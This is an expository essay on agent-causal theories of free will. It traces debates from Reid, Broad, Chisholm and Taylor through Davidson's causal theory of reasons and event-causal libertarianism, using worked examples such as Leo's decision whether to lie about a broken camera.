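# Integrated agent-causal accounts of free action: can reasons explain an action that the agent controls?

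## What a theory of free action has to explain

An integrated agent-causal account is a theory of what makes an action free. Randolph Clarke, a philosopher of action, proposed it in 1993. On his account, a free action is caused both by the person who acts and by that person's having certain reasons to act. Clarke offered it to resolve a long dispute between philosophers who think a free action is caused only by the person's reasons and other mental events and those who think it is caused by the person alone.

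The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* describes free will, at a minimum, as a capacity unique to persons that allows them to control their actions. Most philosophers think that nobody is morally responsible without it, so the dispute over free action bears on praise and blame. A branch that falls on a car can cause a window to break, but no one blames the branch. A theory of free action should explain what a person has, when she acts, that the branch lacks.

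### Leo's decision

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* illustrates the problem with a man named Leo, who is deliberating about whether to tell the truth or lie. To fill in the case, suppose Leo has broken a camera that a friend lent him, and the friend now asks what happened. Leo sees his friend's trust as a reason to tell the truth. He also sees a reason to lie, since he will have to pay for the camera if he tells the truth. He intends to make up his mind now.

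Philosophers focus more on the decision in such a case than on the words that follow it. Leo might decide to tell the truth and then find that the telephone line has gone dead. That would prevent him from confessing, but it wouldn't make his decision any less free.

Suppose that Leo decides to tell the truth because his friend trusts him. To say this is to give a reason-explanation, which explains an action by citing the reason for which the agent did it. Citing a reason that Leo merely had is not enough. He may also have known that the repair shop would eventually give him away, which was a good reason to own up but may have played no part in his decision. A theory of free action must therefore meet a first requirement. If Leo decides for a reason, that reason must explain his decision, and the theory must say what makes the explanation true.

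Most philosophers answer in terms of causes. On the standard theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes it, an agent acts for a reason when the right mental states and events cause the action in the right way and make it reasonable from the agent's own point of view. This theory owes most to Donald Davidson, who argued in 1963 that reasons are causes. The phrase "in the right way" excludes accidents. If the wish to confess so rattled Leo that he dropped the broken camera at his friend's feet, the wish would have caused the truth to come out, but Leo would not have decided to tell it.

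The second demand is for control, which means that it must be up to Leo which decision he makes. In his lecture *Human Freedom and the Self*, Roderick Chisholm (1964), who revived the idea of the agent as a cause in the twentieth century, discussed a man who shoots another. He wrote that if the man is responsible, what was to happen was "entirely up to the man himself". Chisholm meant at least that the man could have fired and could also have refrained.

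Many philosophers hold that free action requires more than open alternatives, because the person must also determine, herself, which alternative she pursues. If a random flicker in Leo's brain had fixed his answer, both answers would have been open, but Leo would not have determined which one he gave. This second demand is for active control, the control that an agent exercises in acting. Leo also had some control beforehand, since he could have spent years training himself to be honest and so raised the odds that he would tell the truth today. Active control concerns what he does when he decides, with those odds already in place.

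### Determinism and its opponents

Determinism is the thesis that a complete description of the universe at some past time, such as 100 million years ago, together with all the laws of nature, allows only one future. If determinism is true, the state of the world long before Leo's birth, together with the laws, allows only one of his two decisions. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, determinism concerns what the past and the laws fix, so it could be true even if no human being could ever work out the future.

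Incompatibilism is the view that no one acts freely if earlier events and the laws of nature determine every event. Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen gave a well-known argument for it, which is set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general article on free will. If determinism is true, Leo's telling the truth is a consequence of the laws and of events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before his birth is up to Leo. So, according to the argument, his telling the truth is not up to him either.

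Compatibilists reject the conclusion. Some of them look at how Leo reaches his decision. If his deliberation can respond to reasons, so that he would have lied had he learned that the truth would endanger someone, they may count him as free even if the past fixed what he would do on this occasion.

Libertarians about free will are incompatibilists who also hold that people sometimes act freely. For a typical libertarian, Leo decides freely only if he could have decided otherwise given exactly the same past and laws of nature. Whether the world allows this is an open question. Quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations, and neuroscience gives little evidence for or against indeterminism in the places where libertarians need it. Much of the dispute over Leo does not depend on the answer, because it concerns what a free decision would be if anyone made one.

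It is also mostly a dispute among libertarians, although a few compatibilists believe that the agent has a causal role of her own. Franklin argues in *If Anyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist, Then Everyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist* that compatibilists have as much reason to believe this as libertarians do.

### Events, substances and causes

An event is something that happens, such as Leo's recognising that his friend trusts him or his deciding to tell the truth. Leo himself is a substance, a thing that persists through time, rather than an event. Clarke, in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”*, uses "substance" broadly, for something that has properties, is not itself a property of anything else, and takes part in events by undergoing change. A wrecking ball and a cupful of water are both substances in this sense.

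Event causation is one event causing another, as when Leo's recognising that his friend trusts him causes his decision. On the standard theory, this is the kind of causation that makes a reason-explanation true.

People also readily speak of substances as causes. They say that water dissolves sugar, or that a wrecking ball knocks down a wall. Most philosophers regard this as shorthand for talk about events. On their view, a substance *s* caused an event *e*₂ just in case some event *e*₁ involving *s* caused *e*₂. To say that the ball caused the wall to fall is to say that the ball's swinging into the wall caused the wall's falling. The same account can apply to Leo. His causing his decision consists in its being caused by certain events involving him, such as his recognising a reason.

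Agent causation is the causation of an event by a person, where this does not consist in causation by events or states involving the person. When agent-causal theorists say that Leo caused his decision, they mean that Leo himself, the persisting man, caused it, and they deny that a list of events inside him would state the same fact more fully. Many people who reject agent causation also say "Leo caused it", so that sentence alone does not show which view a philosopher holds.

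Agent causation appeals to libertarians partly because it makes a substance, and not only events, a cause of the agent's decision. Events can have causes, so Leo's recognising a reason may be one link in a causal chain that goes back before his birth. Something may cause a change in Leo, or cause him to come into existence, but Leo is a substance and cannot himself be an effect. If he, and not merely some event in him, causes his decision, and nothing determines that he will cause it, then the decision literally starts with him.

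Agent-causal theorists disagree about what the agent causes. Some say that Leo causes his decision. Others say that his decision is his causing himself to acquire an intention to tell the truth. Franklin is sympathetic to Clarke's view that nothing of substance about free will depends on which description we choose.

A theory of free action must also explain how anything could cause a decision that is still open. Hobbes and Hume, among many others, thought that a cause must make its effect inevitable. If they were right, a libertarian who says that reasons cause Leo's decision would have to deny that it is free. Quantum physics and an influential 1971 essay by Elizabeth Anscombe weakened their assumption, and few philosophers now accept it. In nondeterministic causation, the cause produces the effect but, given everything that came before, might not have.

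The definition needs some care because a "chancy cause" can mean two things. Suppose there is an even chance that Leo will tell the truth. On one reading, his recognising a reason causes only that chance, and nothing causes his decision. On the other, his recognising the reason causes the decision itself, although there was an even chance that it would not. The decision has a cause only on the second reading, so according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, libertarians who want free actions to have causes are committed to that reading.

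On this view, there is a nonzero probability that Leo's recognising the reason to tell the truth will cause him to decide to tell it, and a nonzero probability that his recognising the reason to lie will cause him to decide to lie. Until he decides, both decisions are open to him.

### Two complaints

Event-causal libertarians hold that mental events, chiefly Leo's recognising certain reasons, cause his free decision nondeterministically, and that the decision needs no further cause. They can readily meet the first demand by adopting the standard account of reason-explanation unchanged, but they have trouble meeting the second.

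If Leo's decision is open in the way that libertarians require, there must be two possible worlds with the same laws of nature and exactly the same history up to the moment of decision, such that he decides to tell the truth in one and to lie in the other. In both worlds he has had the same upbringing, a friend has asked him the same question in the same tone, and each reason has struck him with the same force.

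Leo has a reason for each decision. In the first world, his recognising that his friend trusts him caused the decision, and in the second, his recognising what he would lose by confessing caused it. But both men had the same reasons beforehand, and those reasons did not determine what either would decide. Derk Pereboom, who doubts that anyone has free will, concludes that on the event-causal view "nothing settles whether the decision will occur", and therefore that the agent does not settle it. Timothy O'Connor, who defends agent causation, makes a similar charge in a passage that Franklin quotes. He says that, as far as the agent's direct control goes, which choice occurs seems to be a matter of chance. Event-causal libertarians dispute the charge. Critics of agent causation use the same example against agent-causal theories, in what philosophers call the luck objection.

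Pure agent-causal theorists begin with the second demand. They hold that Leo alone causes his decision, or the intention he forms in making it, and that his reasons do not. On this view, Leo settles which way the decision goes. He causes a decision to tell the truth in one world and a decision to lie in the other.

The complaint against the pure view is that Leo's reasons seem to play no part in producing his decision. He recognised that his friend trusted him and then caused a decision to tell the truth, but the recognition did not cause the decision. What, then, makes it true that he told the truth because his friend trusted him, and not because the repair shop would have given him away? In *An Integrated Agent‐Causal Account* (2003), a chapter of his book on libertarian theories, Clarke argues that O'Connor's view fails to provide for the reason-explanation of free actions, because it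 does not require the agent's having certain reasons to cause the event that the agent directly causes. Defenders of the pure view answer that reasons can explain without causing, so they must explain how.

Some libertarians give a noncausal account, on which a free action need not be caused by anything. On this view, Leo controls his decision simply because deciding is, by its nature, something he does. Critics object that this leaves unclear what his control consists in if he need not bring anything about, and what connects his decision to one of his reasons rather than another.

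Many philosophers have only one of these worries, about control or about reasons, but Clarke is among those who press both. He objects that event-causal libertarianism gives the agent no "further positive powers to causally influence" which of the open alternatives becomes actual (a passage Franklin also quotes). The remedy is to make Leo a cause of his decision. Clarke also objects that the pure agent-causal view gives reasons no causal role, and the remedy is to restore that role. The integrated account applies both remedies to the same decision, so that Leo causes it and his recognising that his friend trusts him causes it too, nondeterministically.

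## 1788 to 1966: the agent as cause, from Reid to Taylor

Clarke's proposal included motives among the causes of action, which agent-causal theorists had refused to do from the start. Thomas Reid, in *The Liberty of Moral Agents*, the fourth of his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), argued that a free person causes her own decisions and that her motives do not. C. D. Broad objected in 1934 that a person could not be a cause of this kind. Roderick Chisholm and Richard Taylor revived the idea in the 1960s and agreed with Reid that motives do not cause free actions.

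Reid argued against "necessitarians" such as Joseph Priestley, who held that every decision follows inevitably from a person's constitution, circumstances and motives. Kohata (2024), in *Thomas Reid on Active Power, Self-government, and Moral Agency*, says that necessitarians typically reduced agency to event causation by beliefs and desires. Reid thought this reduction left out the agent.

### Reid on power and motives

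For Reid, active power is a quality in a cause that enables it to produce an effect, and to act is to exercise that power. An unexercised power produces nothing, but once a cause has the power and exercises it, nothing more is needed for the effect. Reid defined an agent's moral liberty as "a power over the determinations of his own will", which is active power over his own decisions. A man who unlocks a door does so freely if he had both the power to will it and the power not to will it. If his willing was the necessary consequence of something involuntary in his mind, or of his surroundings, he was not free.

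Hobbes and his followers thought this absurd. They argued that a man with power over his will must will to will, and before that will to will to will, without end. Reid answered that a decision is an effect like any other and needs a cause with the power to produce it. That cause is either the person who makes the decision or some other being. If it is the person, he needs no earlier act of will to produce the decision.

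Reid also used the word "cause" much more strictly than most people do. He thought we get the idea of active power from our own voluntary efforts, and can conceive of it only in beings with will and understanding. In his view, a sailor who learns that high tide comes a certain time after the moon has passed its highest point has learned only that one thing regularly follows another, not what causes the tides. Even gravity is not a cause in Reid's sense, because a law of nature is only a rule by which some unknown cause acts. He complained that people loosely call almost anything that precedes and accompanies an effect its cause, including instruments, reasons and motives.

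Reid's claim that motives are not causes is therefore partly less bold than it sounds. Nobody thinks that a motive is an intelligent being with powers of its own. An event-causal theorist could agree with Reid on this and still hold that motives bring about decisions the way floods bring down dams. To rule this out, Reid needed an argument about motives in particular.

One of his arguments is that a motive is something a person merely conceives, and such a thing can neither act nor be acted on. If a man acts for revenge, no item in the world called "revenge" pushes him. The argument works for what the man has in mind, but it does not clearly extend to his having it in mind. In Leo's case, his friend's trust may not cause anything, but Leo's recognising that his friend trusts him is an event, and events can be causes.

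Reid's other argument is against the necessitarian claim that the strongest motive always wins, as the heavier weight always tips a balance. He asked how anyone could tell which motive is strongest. The claim is trivial if the strongest motive is simply whichever one wins, so necessitarians need an independent measure of strength. A bribe of a thousand pounds is plainly a stronger motive than a bribe of a hundred, but it is much harder to compare money with fame, or duty with ambition.

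Reid proposed two tests of a motive's strength. What he called the animal test measures a motive such as hunger by how much effort it takes to resist. The rational test measures a motive by how well it serves our duty and our real happiness. People sometimes act against the strongest motive by either test. A virtuous person often acts against the appetite that is hardest to resist, and a foolish person acts against the better reason. Reid concluded that we can infer people's actions from their motives with great probability, though never with certainty.

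This is a strong argument against the view that motives determine decisions. But it doesn't show that motives never cause them, because a nondeterministic cause sometimes fails to produce its effect. Reid came close to describing such a cause in his account of appetite. He wrote that hunger directly gives the will an impulse that a person with some self-control can resist. He denied that rational motives work like this. In his view, they convince a person that something ought to be done, and only sometimes arouse a passion that pushes toward the same action.

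### Whether advice explains why someone took it

Reid compared the influence of motives to that of advice. It is pointless to advise someone who lacks the power either to do what you recommend or not to do it, so he argued that motives presuppose liberty and cannot threaten it. He also compared opposing motives to lawyers who plead opposite sides of a case. A judge's decision for one side does not show that its lawyer was the more powerful pleader, because the power to pass sentence belongs to the judge.

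We can test the comparison by giving Leo two advisers. His sister tells him to own up because his friend trusts him. A neighbour tells him to own up because the repair shop will give him away. Leo listens to both and takes his sister's advice. Ordinarily we would explain this by saying that her advice moved him and the neighbour's did not. If advice causes nothing, we need another explanation.

Reid could point out that Leo heard his sister's advice, understood it, had the power to follow it, and did what she recommended. But all of this is also true of the neighbour's advice. Adding that Leo made the decision himself doesn't help, since he would have made it himself whichever adviser he had heeded.

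The courtroom comparison does not solve this problem, because the grounds a judge gives for a ruling may not be the reasons for which she made it. A judge who took a bribe can still publish flawless legal reasoning. Leo, too, could sincerely tell himself that he owned up out of friendship when he really did it because he was afraid of the repair shop.

Advice can explain something about a decision even if it causes nothing. If we know what Leo's sister told him, we can see the reasons in favor of his decision, and that he may not have made it on a whim. We may also expect a sensible person to follow good advice more often than bad. But we cannot yet tell whether Leo followed his sister's advice on this occasion.

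The difficulty would remain even if his sister had been his only adviser. Reid insisted that people often act with no motive. Someone who owes a shilling and has two hundred equally good ones hands one over with no reason for picking that one. He also thought that people can defy every motive they have, out of caprice or obstinacy. So Leo might have heard his sister's advice, paid no attention to it, and owned up on impulse. He would then have done what she advised without taking her advice, and Reid did not say how that differs from taking it.

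### Broad's objection about dates

In his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, *Determinism, Indeterminism, and Libertarianism* (1934), C. D. Broad attacked the other half of Reid's view, the claim that a person can be a cause. C. A. Campbell, a libertarian, praised Broad's careful statement of the problem in his own Gifford Lectures.

Broad began from moral judgments. If I say you ought not to have done something, I imply that you could have avoided it. Many philosophers took this to mean that you would have avoided it if you had willed to. Broad thought this was not enough, and gave the example of a man who gradually becomes addicted to morphine. At every stage, he would abstain if he willed it with enough force and persistence. By the end he can no longer will it with that much force, and we hesitate to say that he ought to abstain.

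What Broad called categorical responsibility therefore requires that a person could have acted otherwise, where "could have" does not just mean "would have if something had been different". At the least, the laws of nature and the conditions at the time must not fix how strongly he desires each option, or how much effort he makes in support of one of them. But if the effort is merely undetermined, it is an accident, and Broad found it hard to see how anyone could deserve praise or blame for it.

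Broad believed that libertarians also want to say that the agent determines the effort himself, "considered as a substance or continuant" ("continuant" here means substance). He called this supposed relation "non-occurrent causation", because the cause is not an occurrence, and argued that it is impossible.

1. Putting forth an effort is an event, which begins at a certain moment.
2. If anything determines an event to begin at a certain moment, the total cause must include another event, because only events have dates, and something without a date could not determine when an event happens.
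3. On the libertarian view, the total cause of the effort is the agent, who is not an event, and it includes no events.
4. So the agent cannot determine the effort in the way that libertarians suppose.

Broad took "the cat killed the mouse" as shorthand for a statement about events, so he did not count it as evidence for non-occurrent causation. He thought some people believed in such causation because they say that the Moral Law, or Conscience, determined what a man did, and the Moral Law is certainly not an event. In his view, the Moral Law causes nothing. The man came to believe that an act would be right, his desire to do right was stirred, and both events were among the causes of his effort. Broad thus distinguished what a person thinks of from the event of his thinking of it, which Reid had failed to do. He also treated reasons as causes, almost thirty years before Davidson.

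One could object to Broad's second premise that people do have dates, since Leo was born in a certain year and is alive today. This answers the argument as Broad worded it, but the underlying problem remains. Leo was also alive yesterday, when the broken camera was already on his table, and he decided nothing then. If Leo is the whole cause of his decision, the whole cause was present yesterday without the effect.

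Reid's account offered one reply. An agent produces an effect only when he exercises his power, and Leo can exercise his power at noon, which gives his decision a date. But if exercising the power is an event distinct from the decision, Broad can ask what causes that event. The agent would have to cause it by exercising his power again, which would begin the regress that Hobbes threatened. If exercising the power is just Leo's causing his decision, as Reid's answer to Hobbes suggests, there is no regress, but nothing in the exercise explains why it took place at noon.

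An agent-causal theorist could also point to events that make the decision possible without causing it. Leo could not decide what to tell his friend until he knew that his friend was asking, and the friend asked at noon. This explains why Leo did not answer yesterday, but not why he decided when he did rather than a minute later.

But libertarians need not accept that anything explains this. Broad saw no obvious objection to events that are not completely determined. His target was the view that the agent completely determines the effort, including when it occurs. An agent-causal theorist may give up that view and claim only that the agent causes the decision, without determining exactly when it occurs. She then has to reject Broad's claim that every cause of an event must include another event. Broad thought this claim self-evident and supported it mainly with rhetorical questions, so its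 force depends on whether one shares his intuition. Philosophers returned to this claim much later, when they argued about whether any substance can be a cause.

### Chisholm's unmoved mover

Thirty years after Broad's lecture, Chisholm defended the kind of causation that Broad had rejected. He argued that if other events cause every event in a man's act, the man is not responsible for the act. A weak-willed man overwhelmed by a "flood of desire" is no more responsible than a weak dam broken by a flood. If nothing causes the act, nobody is responsible for it either. The remaining possibility is that the man himself causes at least one of the events in the act.

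Chisholm used two medieval terms, "transeunt" for event causation and "immanent" for agent causation. He illustrated them with Aristotle's remark about a man whose hand moves a staff, which moves a stone. The staff's motion causes the stone's, the hand's motion causes the staff's, and muscles and nerves cause the hand's, all by transeunt causation. But somewhere in the chain, presumably in the brain, the man causes an event that no other event causes.

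This sounds odd, since the man may not know that he has a brain. Chisholm replied that we make many things happen without doing them in the ordinary sense. When a man picks up a staff, he also stirs particles of air and frees some blades of grass from the staff's weight, perhaps without knowing it. He makes the event in his brain happen in the same way, except that it comes before the staff's motion and helps to cause it.

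It is harder to say how the agent's causing the brain event differs from the event's merely happening, since Chisholm accepted that the agent undergoes no change that brings the event about and does nothing else in order to produce it. Chisholm answered that in one case the agent caused the event and in the other he did not. He told anyone who finds this unsatisfying to ask the same question about events. If we ask how B's causing A differs from B's happening and then A's happening, the only answer is that B caused A. The puzzle is about causation in general, so everyone who believes in causes must face it.

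The comparison is fair if the complaint is only that Chisholm did not define causing. But when the cause is an event, we can usually explain why the effect happened when it did. The dam broke when it did because the flood reached it then, and we can check this against similar dams that no flood has reached. Chisholm's man exists before, during and after the brain event, and nothing about him has to change for it to occur, so Chisholm's account is especially vulnerable to Broad's question about timing.

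Chisholm also suggested, following Reid, that we understand causation by events only because we first know what it is to make something happen ourselves. Even if we get the concept of causation this way, the cause we are aware of may be an event, such as our trying, rather than a persisting self.

Chisholm held that each of us, "when we act, is a prime mover unmoved". We cause certain events, and nothing causes us to cause them, so our desires do not cause us to act when we act freely. He reasoned that if a man's beliefs and desires caused him to fire a gun, he could not have done anything else. This relies on the old assumption that causes make their effects inevitable. Without that assumption, the argument gives no reason to deny that desires are among the causes of free actions.

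Chisholm still wanted motives to have some influence, and turned to Leibniz's idea that they incline without necessitating. He described a public official with limited scruples, who would never solicit a bribe. But if the official learned that someone was about to leave $10,000 for him behind the garage, he could not bring himself to prevent it. On Chisholm's definition, a motive necessitates if it makes a man unable to resist acting to bring an event about, and inclines if it makes him unable to resist letting the event happen. The official's desire for money inclines him without necessitating him, because he can resist seeking the bribe but cannot resist letting it happen.

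This gives the desire a real influence, but only where the official cannot resist, in letting the money come. Where he can resist, and so on Chisholm's view acts freely, the definition does not connect the desire with what he does. Suppose he solicits a bribe, although he could have refrained. He wants to pay a gambling debt, and he also wants to embarrass his employer. Each motive may incline him without necessitating him, but Chisholm's definition gives us no way to tell which one he acted on.

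### Taylor on purposes

Richard Taylor's *Action and Purpose* (1966) gives a more direct account of what motives explain. Holton's *Free Will IV* (2009) lists Taylor and Chisholm among the libertarians who believe in agent causation. Taylor argued that a person's freedom to choose is more than several events being causally possible, because the idea of choosing already involves a person who acts.

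Taylor also held that explaining an action by its purpose does not give its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adapting a case of Carl Ginet's, describes a woman who has left her glasses in a room where a friend is now asleep. If we say that she went in to get her glasses, we cite her goal. Getting the glasses cannot have caused her to go in, because it had not happened yet and might never happen if the friend had moved them. A causal theorist will reply that her desire for the glasses came first and caused her to go in. Taylor denied that a statement of her purpose means this. On his view, she caused her own movement, and her purpose makes sense of it without being a further cause.

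This division is neater than Reid's comparison with advice, because Taylor did not have to explain how something could influence an agent without affecting her. And we often understand what people are doing by learning what they are trying to achieve, without any theory of what goes on inside them.

But the woman also wants to wake her friend, because she would like his company, although she knows that he needs his sleep. She believes that going in will help her both to get her glasses and to wake him. Suppose that she goes in to get her glasses and not to wake him. Both aims make sense of her going in, and she is aware of both. Taylor could correctly say that only one of them is her purpose, but that is the fact that needs explaining.

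Reid and Chisholm had no better answer. The woman has, in effect, two pieces of advice to enter the room, and two motives that incline her to enter without necessitating it. If she is an unmoved mover, she causes the same movement whichever desire she acts on. Broad allowed desires to be causes, so he could have said that one desire brought about her action and the other did not, but he was lecturing on responsibility and did not take up the question. Davidson had already raised it in 1963, when he challenged philosophers who denied that reasons are causes to say what else could make one of the woman's desires, and not the other, the reason she went in.

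## 1963 to 1990: Davidson's challenge and the answers to it

In the early 1960s, many philosophers of action denied that reasons could be causes. They followed the later Wittgenstein in thinking that we explain an action by fitting it into a pattern of goals, rules and expectations, and they thought causes belonged to a different kind of explanation. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning this consensus, with his paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). His *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) reprints it with "Agency" (1971), where he criticised agent causation, and "Freedom to Act" (1973), where he described a problem in his own theory that he could not solve.

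### Having a reason and acting on it

Davidson argued that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude, such as a desire or a sense of duty, towards actions of a certain kind, and believes that her action is of that kind. He called this pair her primary reason. Suppose a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light, and this also alerts a prowler he doesn't know is there. Davidson counted this as a single action with several descriptions. The man's reason explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler.

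Davidson's opponents could accept all of this and say that the man's desire and belief explain his action by showing what he saw in flipping the switch. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. A man who wants to lose weight and thinks that exercise would help may exercise only for the company at the gym. His desire explains his exercising only if he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight. According to Davidson, what makes this "because" true is that the desire and the belief cause the action.

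He also described someone who is poisoning Charles. The poisoner wants to save Charles pain, and also wants him out of the way. Either motive would make sense of the act, and the poisoner may be wrong about which one made him do it. If reasons are causes, we can easily say what his mistake is. He thinks that mercy moved him, but the other motive did. If reasons explain an action only by making sense of it, both motives explain the poisoning equally well, and there seems to be nothing for him to get wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought that only causation could account for the fact that we have many reasons for what we do but act on just one. (A causal theorist can add that people sometimes act on several reasons at once, when several of them are causes.)

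A. I. Melden had suggested that the setting of an action explains it. A driver approaches a turn, knows that he ought to signal and how to do so by raising his arm, and raises his arm. Davidson pointed out that the setting gives the driver a reason to raise his arm but doesn't show that he raised it for that reason, since he might have been waving to a friend.

Davidson argued that, without a satisfactory alternative, the best case for the causal theory is that it alone promises to explain the connection between a reason and an action. He did not claim to have proved that no alternative was possible, so one successful alternative would defeat his argument. Anyone who agrees that people act for reasons, but denies that reasons are causes, needs such an alternative. Reid, Chisholm and Taylor are in this position, as are later agent-causal theorists who say that the agent alone causes her decision.

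Philosophers are still looking for a non-causal answer to Davidson's challenge. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, proposes that a person acts for certain reasons when, for those reasons, she settles the question of whether to act, thereby intends to act, and carries out her intention. She believes this account avoids the objections that led Davidson to causation. But the account uses the words "for those reasons", and Davidson wanted to know what makes such words true. Hieronymi accepts that she has not analysed the agent's activity in settling a question.

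Davidson also had to show that reasons can cause actions. One objection was that desires and beliefs are lasting states, whereas an action needs an event to set it off. He replied that noticing something, such as a turn coming up on the road, is an event. Another objection was that causes require laws, and no strict law links reasons with actions, since people who face the same threat respond differently. Davidson agreed that there is no such law but thought that reasons could still cause actions. Suppose that one newspaper reports a hurricane on page 5, and the next day another reports a catastrophe on page 13. The hurricane may have caused the catastrophe, although no law connects events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13. Davidson thought that some law must cover the two events, but it may describe them in different terms. Likewise, the law that covers a desire and an action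 may be a law of physics that mentions neither desires nor actions.

On this theory, the agent's having a reason causes her action, and this cause can differ from the reason she would give. Hieronymi describes Erin, who leaves a room because she mistakenly thinks a meeting is over. Erin would say that she left because the meeting had ended. The meeting's ending can't have caused her to leave, since it had not ended, but her belief that it had ended could have.

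### When a reason causes an action in the wrong way

Philosophers soon found cases in which a person's desire or intention causes just what she wanted, but she doesn't bring it about intentionally. They call this deviant causation. In a 1966 example of Chisholm's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a nephew sets out to kill his uncle for an inheritance. As he drives to his uncle's house, he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. His intention led to the death, but he did not kill his uncle intentionally.

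Davidson discussed a similar case of Daniel Bennett's, in which a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. David Armstrong had suggested requiring that the result come about in roughly the way the agent had reasoned it would, which here means that the trigger fires the gun and the bullet hits the victim. This requirement excludes both the stampede and the nephew's accident.

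It does not help with a case that Davidson found much harder. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens, though he never chose to let go. Here, the deviant part of the chain lies inside the climber, between his attitudes and the movement of his hand. We might require that his attitudes first cause a further desire to loosen his hold, and that this desire cause the movement. But he may again have been unnerved at either step, when his original attitudes caused the further desire or when that desire caused his hand to open.

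Davidson concluded that attitudes must cause an action in the right way, but he despaired of spelling out what the right way is. In 1963 he had hoped for a full statement of the conditions for acting intentionally, and he later acknowledged that the climber example had ended that hope. Other philosophers have been less pessimistic and have proposed various solutions since the 1970s. Some critics think the example is a symptom of a deeper fault, which is that the theory leaves out the agent.

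Deviant causation is a limited problem for Davidson's position. The climber's case shows that a reason can cause a movement without being a reason for which the person acted, so causation by a reason is not enough for acting on it. It does not show that a person can act on a reason that has no part in causing what she does, and the challenge of 1963 concerned only that possibility. Still, Davidson's opponents can fairly say that he has not fully explained the "because" either.

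### Whether "the agent caused it" explains anything

In "Agency", Davidson asked what relation between a person and an event makes the event her action. Causation between events gives part of the answer. Suppose a queen moves her hand and so pours poison into the king's ear. Her moving her hand counts as killing him because it caused his death. In Davidson's view, she performs only one action, and "the rest is up to nature". We can describe that action by its effects, as a killing, without adding a second action.

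This explains why the killing is the queen's only if the movement of her hand is also hers. Davidson called that movement a primitive action, because she does not do it by doing something else. An agent-causal theorist will say that the movement is hers because she caused it. Davidson replied with a dilemma. Her causing the movement either is an event distinct from the movement or is not.

Suppose that the agent's causing of her action is a further event. If that event is also an action of hers, then moving her hand was not primitive after all, and we have to ask what makes the earlier action hers. If it is not an action, then we are explaining her action by a causing that is not something she does, which is more obscure than what we wanted to explain.

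If instead her causing the movement is not a further event, then saying that she caused her action seems to tell us only that she was its agent, which we already knew.

Davidson thought that the word "cause" gives a false impression of progress when we say that an agent caused her action. If a brick broke a window, we can mention an event, the brick's movement, and look for evidence of a law that connects such movements with broken windows. He wrote that "nothing is explained" in the agent's case, because there is no second event to mention and no law to look for.

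An agent-causal theorist can reply that the agent's action is her causing some other event, and that she does not cause the action itself. Thad Botham defends a version of this view in *Agent-Causation Revisited*. He holds that a person acts freely only if she herself, and not another event, causes some event, but that nothing produces the free action. Leo's decision, for example, would be his causing himself to intend to tell the truth. This requires no earlier event in which he causes the decision, so there is no regress. The analysis is still informative, because a hypnotist could make Leo intend to tell the truth without his deciding to, and because event-causal theorists hold that Leo's own part in an ordinary decision is only causation by events in him.

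I think this reply answers the dilemma, but it only partly answers the complaint that agent causation explains nothing. If Leo caused his intention, we know whose doing it was, but not why he formed this intention rather than the opposite one. An agent-causal theorist can reasonably answer that question by citing Leo's reasons, but she then has to say how those reasons explain what he did, which is what Davidson asked in 1963.

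Davidson had no complete theory of agency to replace the one he criticised. He proposed that an event is a person's action if she does it intentionally under some description. An officer who sinks one ship while meaning to sink another has acted, because he intentionally sank the ship in front of him. But Davidson could not say fully what it is to do something intentionally, and in his introduction to the essays he admitted that his request for an analysis of agency "goes unanswered". It would therefore be unfair to reject agent causation merely because its defenders treat an agent's causing something as basic.

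### Davidson's theory without determinism

Davidson was not a libertarian, and he found the arguments he knew against the compatibility of freedom and determinism at most superficially plausible. But his argument about reasons does not depend on determinism. To pick out the poisoner's real motive, we need to know which motive caused the act, and a motive can cause an act without making it inevitable.

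Event-causal libertarians therefore kept Davidson's theory of acting for a reason but required the causation to be nondeterministic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the simplest version adds only this requirement to those of a good compatibilist theory. David Wiggins proposed a view of this type in 1973, and Robert Nozick, Peter van Inwagen and Robert Kane developed others over the next dozen years.

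The encyclopedia gives the example of Elena, who is choosing between two options. Suppose the choice is whether to take a job in another city. She sees fairly strong reasons to go and somewhat weaker reasons to stay, and she decides to go. Her recognition of the reasons to go and her judgement that they were stronger caused the decision, but as in Leo's case, they might not have, and her weaker reasons might have caused her to stay. On this view, her active control consists in the right mental events causing her decision in the right way.

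On this theory, whichever way Elena decides, she decides for a reason, and we can explain her decision the way we explain people's actions every day. If she wants both the higher salary and some distance from her brother, but only the salary moves her, we can say what distinguishes the desire that moves her from the one that doesn't. The theory also avoids Broad's objection to agent causation, because all the causes of her decision are events, which have dates. It requires only the kind of causation we already need to describe a brick breaking a window.

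Libertarians who adopt Davidson's theory have to reconsider his view of laws. He held that every cause and its effect fall under some law. If Elena's recognising a reason might not have led to her decision, the law covering the two events can only be probabilistic. Alternatively, libertarians can agree with Anscombe that causes need not fall under exceptionless laws.

They also disagree about where the indeterminism belongs. In the 1990s, Alfred Mele described a view that places it earlier, during deliberation. It might be a matter of chance which of Elena's beliefs come to mind as she thinks about the job. Those beliefs may then lead her to a judgment about what is best, and the judgment may determine her decision. This keeps chance away from the moment of decision, where it seems most likely to reduce her control. But on this view, Elena could decide freely even though earlier events, none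 of them up to her, determined her decision. Most incompatibilists would not call such a decision free. They put the indeterminism between her reasons and her decision, as in the simple version of the theory.

Event-causal libertarians who adopt Davidson's theory also face its problem of deviant causation, since Elena's reasons must cause her decision in the right way. Compatibilists who accept the theory have the same problem, so it doesn't count against libertarians in particular. Agent-causal theorists more often object that Elena herself has too little to do with which way she decides.

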